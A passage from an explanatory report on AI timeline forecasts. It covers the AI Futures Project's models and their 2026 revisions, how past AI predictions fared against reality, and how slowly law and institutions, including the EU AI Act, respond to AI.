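The newspapers misleadingly compared 2027, which was a mode (the single most likely year), with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median value. They also attributed that newer date to Kokotajlo, although the group's website was then showing results from Lifland's inputs. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had not made its old medians or its new mode easy to find.

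Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later. A reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have overestimated the delay at seven years.

### How the model turns a trend into a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind the scenario. It works in three stages:

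1. It extrapolates METR's time horizon until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The trend runs against effective compute instead of the calendar, so it slows if companies run short of chips or money and speeds up if AI does more of the research.
2. It estimates how long AI then needs to match the best human researchers in "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. That gives the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher.
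3. It works out how fast AI improves itself once people are no longer needed for the research.

A computer runs the model many times, each time drawing the inputs from ranges the forecaster finds plausible. The forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. Some inputs come from data, but the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

Two of those guesses matter a great deal in the first stage. One is how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, or about ten more doublings, which would take almost three and a half years at four months each.

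The other guess, which Kokotajlo and Lifland both make, is that the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. When Kokotajlo assumed steady exponential growth and changed nothing else, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked this part of the original model in June 2025. As *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* explains, the faster curve started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time. The doublings then take 4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on, and however many there are, they add up to less than

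4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had already tried the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The 10% figure had no range of uncertainty either, although it was one of the inputs that affected the result most.

Lifland's defence, in the interview with AXRP, is that the time horizon must eventually become infinite. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, there is no length at which it fails half the time, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Long tasks also share many skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks should take less new learning than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks.

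This is a good argument that growth must speed up at some point if AI will surpass people at everything, but it doesn't show that the point is 2027 rather than 2047. Lifland agrees that the shape of the curve is very hard to set, and calls this one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with the disagreement over how long a horizon is enough. By the time the critique appeared, Lifland had released an updated model that included uncertainty about how much less time each doubling takes than the one before.

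### Why the new model gave later dates

With Lifland's median inputs and the faster curve, the old model put a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. According to the AI Futures Project, the five years break down roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
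| New estimates of the inputs, including slower growth of the 80% time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower future growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Slower AI progress than expected explains only part of one row. The largest item was a correction to the old model, which didn't account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way.

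The last stage is also slower in the new model. In the old one, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so if the first took six months, five would take 17 months. In the new model's median case, with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, and five would take 45 months. The uncertainty is wide, and the doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations.

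Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. Events in 2026 fit his intuition better than the model's forecast.

### Extrapolating uplift instead

By August 2026 the group had found a measure it preferred to the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

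months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x and a target of 20x for an Automated Coder, with the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

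Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Target of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

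The target, which nobody can observe yet, affects the forecast date least. Raising it by more than half delays the date by less than four months. This is the method's main advantage over using time horizons, where the choice of target can shift the date by years.

Its weakness is the data. The 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the 1.2x is the top of the range in a METR study that METR itself thought too low. The two figures describe roughly the same period but give dates 20 months apart. The doubling time is just as uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

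The third method extrapolates from revenue. The leading company's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, convert that revenue to a score on the index, and estimate when AI will reach that score.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is only a modest reason, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his inputs for uplift.

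### The three updates of 2026

The dates moved earlier three times in 2026. Until November the group's main milestone was the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons for the April change. METR had released its new set of tasks, and newer models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That last change rests on his judgement, and at four months per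 doubling it accounts for about six months of the move in his forecast. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The August changes were smaller, especially Lifland's, and the forecasts remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

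In August the group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. It had been vague about this before, though some of the authors had assumed it all along. The dates therefore don't account for governments or companies holding AI back.

Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

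On 10 November all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

The forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved earlier by a year or more, to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given November 2027 for the Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone, so comparing those two dates would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

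The group used several methods to reach the new date. Simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. It was later when they also required the futures to match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026.

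Filtering in this way is reasonable if the model is sound and one of the less likely outcomes happened to occur. But a result so improbable under the model is also a sign that something in the model is wrong. The authors looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion, which is a good reason to give the simple extrapolations more weight than the filtered model.

### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares how fast each measure moved with its pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. A score of 50% means that something the scenario placed one year after publication would take two years.

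| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | The group's April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Growing through 2025 | Behind, mainly because the group lowered its estimate of the starting point |

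Overall, the measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, so the result depends on the grouping. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes place during 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. By August 2026, they put the pace at 70–90% of what they had predicted.

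The time horizon forecast scored well, but progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the group originally published, which contained a mistake. The good score also applies only to METR's tasks. Naam calculates that the original scenario's 80% time horizons are more than 100 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

The most important measure in the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, because everything after early 2027 depends on it. In February 2026 the authors thought the real speed-up was behind the scenario's. In November, using METR's estimate, they put it five months ahead. AI did improve a lot in those nine months, but such a large change also shows how poorly anyone can measure the speed-up.

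### Objections to the November forecast

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, asks what Anthropic's researchers would give up to keep their AI. If AI made each of them seven times as fast, as one explanation of METR's estimate requires, software progress would be 7^0.55, or 2.9, times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Losing 91% of Anthropic's experimental compute would cancel that gain, so the company should prefer that loss to losing its AI. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

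OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This is useful evidence that people exaggerate when they estimate their speed-up as a multiple. But the question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the answer excludes any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided. It also comes from a different company.

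Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. Many people who expect AGI to arrive late think that AI will lack data, or a clear way to check answers, in fields outside AI research. METR's report covers only AI research, so it should not change their minds on this point. The objection is a strong reason to doubt the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but hardly a reason to doubt a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

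The group answers that automated researchers would quickly find ways around such obstacles. Kokotajlo expects AI to help produce the missing breakthroughs, such as learning continuously from experience, soon after it transforms research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position, treating the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence.

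Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) thinks the AI 2027 group moved its dates in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

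## How accurate have predictions about AI been?

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2027 yet, but people have predicted AI's progress since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Early forecasters expected human-level AI far too soon. Since about 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, although some well-known predictions about jobs and products still gave dates that were too early.

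### The optimism of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosive development in science around 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, so his estimate of the time remaining had grown from 16 years to 24.

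People often cite this record as a reason to discount today's forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) read many of the old predictions in context and concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers exaggerate how optimistic the field was. In his most quoted prediction, from 1960, Simon said machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said the quote was made up, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

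The oldest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The first two groups, more than half of the respondents, were too optimistic.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders. Leading researchers therefore expected human-level AI too soon in only one period, which is weak evidence that forecasters always do.

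### Failed predictions since 2015

Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021 and still do. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) grades prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and marked four of those five as missed. One of the four was Hinton's. In the others, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the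 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025.

One success in five is a poor score, but the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. Some verdicts also depend on how the wording is interpreted. Programmers were already using AI agents in 2025, so Altman's prediction fails only if joining the workforce means more than that.

### Superforecasters and the tests

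Forecasters with good records made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on two tests a year ahead. On MATH, a set of high-school math competition problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. They expected 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 50%. On MMLU, which covers exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%.

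Cotra and Kelsey Piper write on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress on MATH. He did much better a year later, when the two results fell near the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters again underestimated these scores in the second year.

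The largest test of this kind is the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what later happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
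| The score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated all four results. If the results are treated as independent, their combined probability was about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But they were not independent, because a better language model does better on all four, so the experts' lead is much smaller than those odds suggest.

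The forecasters were too optimistic about some new technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

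Both groups also underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. Cotra's 2020 model made errors about algorithms, but it projected that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts from a survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI scored the predictions of its 421 respondents, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter and social media. They expected unusually fast progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

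| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
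| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents' FrontierMath forecasts were so accurate partly because of when they answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast made before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, with a year left in the forecast period.

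Respondents underestimated revenue the most, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But a respondent who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would still have guessed too low, at $19 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Cotra, who came third in that survey, seems to have underestimated progress in 2026. On 14 January she forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already felt "much too conservative", and that she now expected more than 100 hours by December. METR can't reliably measure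 horizons that long, but recent models' reported success with week-long tasks suggests that the January forecast was too low.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

The writer Benjamin Todd compared groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who expected what these leaders predicted for the next six months to take 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

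The main numbers Todd gives are:

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached by spring 2026 |
| The same | Todd | 6 hours | On track |
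| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. Other experts also underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the median expert expected AI to score 55% on the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

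Forecasts of the time horizon can go out of date quickly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Todd's scoring is limited because it rests on a small number of questions that he chose. He also has an interest in the answer, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he reports his own misses and the forecasts that may prove too high, such as his median of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies by the end of 2026. *AI 2027* is a partial exception to his finding, because it overestimated the pace of most measures even though it underestimated revenue.

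### The mathematics miss

Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics research. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

AI solved one of them 21 months later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) calls 2026 perhaps the most dramatic year in mathematics since Euclid.

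This forecast missed badly. Half of all events should arrive before the forecaster's median date, but this one arrived within 21 months when the median was 29 years away. If the chance of success is the same every year, the chance of success that early is only about 4%.

Other groups did little better. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

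There was some warning that AI would progress quickly in mathematics. In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that they would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had submitted it. They also predicted that progress would not level off soon and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked, which happened within four months. Yet according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), professional forecasters that summer still saw only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem in 2026.

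### Why test scores surprised people

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise when progress is steady.

Scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve, with slow gains at first, then fast ones, then slow ones again near 100%. The trend is easier to extend using the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p) for a score of p, because steady progress multiplies the odds by a similar factor each year. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which raised the odds about 34-fold. Another nine months at that rate would give a score of 91%, close to the actual 94%. Adding percentage points at the old rate would have given only about 70%.

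This method is easier to apply in hindsight. The right scale helps, but the choice of starting point can still change the forecast a lot. A forecaster who started from o3's 24% instead of the earlier 2% would have seen the odds only double during 2025, and would have predicted 55% for September 2026.

### Why jobs and output surprised people less

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The predictions about radiologists and robotaxis failed because they overestimated how much would change. The 2025 survey's respondents also guessed too high when they forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's main problem.

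AI affects economic output only once people use it for valuable work, and a job includes more than the tasks in a test. An AI that reads scans accurately does not replace a radiologist who also performs procedures and talks to other doctors.

Revenue is an exception to this pattern, because forecasters underestimated it even though it is a real-world effect. But revenue can grow a great deal without showing up much in national statistics. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at $100 billion a year, is about a third of 1% of the US economy.

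### Which predictions people can score

Part of the recent pattern may come from checking forecasts before their dates arrive. Suppose forecasters in 2024 predicted a median solution date of 2034 for each of ten unsolved problems, and five are solved before then and five after. Someone who checks in 2026 may find that one has already been solved. The forecast for that problem will look like an underestimate of progress, while nobody can yet judge the forecasts for the other nine.

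The same applies to several of Todd's comparisons, because a forecast for December that is checked in October can already have proved too low but usually can't yet have proved too high. It does not apply to the 2025 survey or to Steinhardt's contest, whose questions had fixed dates that had passed. The superforecasters' errors on MATH are therefore better evidence of a real tendency to underestimate progress than any list of milestones that arrived early.

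Forecasters also prefer questions that a number can settle. Companies track the same numbers, and some train their models specifically to raise them. The record is therefore much better evidence about forecasts of AI performance on tasks with clear right answers than about forecasts of whether a parliament will pass a law or how voters will react.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, writes that its technical predictions mostly came true but most of its predictions about politics and culture failed. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, with AI assistants everywhere by 2026. Nardo thinks politics and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, which makes the forecasters' good record on technology less useful.

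### Intervals that are too narrow

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each one, they had to give a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 90% of their ranges should contain the answer in the long run.

Before any of the forecast dates arrived, Carlini (2025) could already tell that readers' forecasts about AI had failed. One question asked readers for a range for the share of human competitors that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. No possible answer fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half the readers must be wrong. Any reader could have been certain of being right by answering "0% to 100%".

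Carlini found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models would never be useful. The readers were volunteers who may have spent little time on their answers, so professional forecasters might do better. But Cotra is an expert, and her January forecast was out of date within weeks. The true range for any AI timeline is probably wider than the one given, in both directions.

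### From one year to several decades

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, partly to find out whose longer-term forecasts deserve more weight. So far, short-term accuracy has been a poor guide. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who gave later dates.

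People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI compares Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. The two differ largely over how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI.

Long-range forecasts are also less carefully considered than they look. After the 2022 tournament, its AI specialists gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. When asked about the same event by 2100, they gave a 5% chance. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports a smaller inconsistency of the same kind among the superforecasters. Only 23 AI specialists answered, but their answers suggest that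 the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked.

Repeated errors in one direction are still a reason to trust a group's other forecasts less. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. They also gave a 2.3% chance to an olympiad result that came three years later, so their 1% deserves little confidence. Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. In 2022 their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. In LEAP's 2026 survey, which used a different definition, the superforecasters' date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

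Predictions about AI have been very wrong in both directions. A computer took four times as long to become chess champion as Simon expected, while AI solved a Millennium problem in about a seventeenth of the time researchers expected. People who are right about the next test score can still be wrong about when AI will transform society, so this record doesn't show that the earliest forecasts are right.

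### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too. In July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a benchmark of questions about world events and economic data, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving while the human baseline has stayed the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.

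The Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions, also points to near parity between them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, even though their methods work well on most other subjects.

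## How quickly do governments and other institutions respond to AI?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will transform society, but the time institutions take to respond to AI is mostly documented. Regulators have acted against some AI products within weeks, but the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law so far, will take more than seven years to go from first draft to full effect.

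### Why law falls behind technology

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that the pacing problem is getting worse because technologies are developing ever faster while legal oversight, if anything, is slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise their rules, and courts take years. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none.

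Some problems also fall outside any regulator's job. Marchant told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that regulators traditionally ask whether a product is safe and whether it works. New technologies raise other questions, such as how they affect privacy and personal autonomy.

Even a new rule can be out of date, because lawmakers write it for the technology they see at the time. The introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), gives the example of privacy rules for information technology, which often cover an earlier version of the technology.

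Three decades earlier, the British scholar David Collingridge had described a deeper difficulty, the "dilemma of control", in *The social control of technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and resist change. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily reverse or correct if they turn out badly. He did not think better prediction would solve the dilemma.

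*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that industrial democracies have cut pollution and made flying very safe. The dilemma is therefore false if taken literally, since it would mean that nobody can ever control a harmful technology. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine may be hard to understand, but chemists already know what its exhaust does. Nuclear power stations are harder to analyse, but there are few of them, skilled organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

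The same article lists risks that societies handle badly, including those that work through newly discovered mechanisms, depend on how people react to a technology, or come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI has all of these features, although many individual uses of AI do not.

Regulation often arrives late even when it succeeds. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments required manufacturers to make cleaner ones. The rules still worked because air recovers once people stop polluting it. A late response to AI would work only if people can also undo the harm.

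### Harari's argument about self-correction

Harari's best argument that AI could outpace people is about institutions rather than biology. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he argues that societies survive if they can find and correct their own mistakes. Elections let voters remove a government that has failed. Scientists correct errors through peer review and repeated experiments, as Australian Book Review notes in its review. Elections alone are not enough, because dictators hold them too. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari says a democracy also needs courts and news media that the government does not control.

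Self-correction takes time, because somebody has to notice the mistake and persuade others before anything changes. Fortune (2023) reported that Harari told the CogX audience that people are very adaptable but "we don't have this time". Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and armies are adopting AI. Technology companies say they could switch off a dangerous system, but Harari thinks this would work only for a small, contained fault. Shutting down every hospital that had come to rely on AI would be as impossible as halting the Industrial Revolution would have been. This is Collingridge's dilemma with less time between the early stage and the late one.

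The severity of the problem depends on which institution has to correct the mistake. If the time horizon of AI (the length of task it completes half the time) grows 3.6-fold a year, it grows about 170-fold between elections held every four years. But judges and regulators can act between elections. The argument that AI could outpace institutions is strongest for mistakes that stay hidden for years. Harari's example is social media, where companies told algorithms to increase engagement and the algorithms learned to promote outrage, which nobody had asked for. Researchers still disagree about how much damage this did, so societies have had trouble identifying the mistake.

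In Big Think's *Institutions' Role in Governing AI*, Harari calls for "living institutions" with talented staff and the best technology, so that they can spot dangers as they appear. He doesn't recommend writing detailed rules in advance, since nobody can foresee what AI will do. He says little about what powers these institutions should have, though they couldn't correct a danger without the power to act on it.

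He also thinks people are short of time partly because they don't trust one another. According to the Keio University X Dignity Center, he said that AI developers tell him they can't slow down because they can't trust their competitors, then say they can trust the superintelligent AI they are building. If he is right, an agreement that competitors could verify would give institutions more time, even if they responded no faster.

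### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the law firm Cooley notes, but its rules take effect in stages. According to the law firm CMS, the bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

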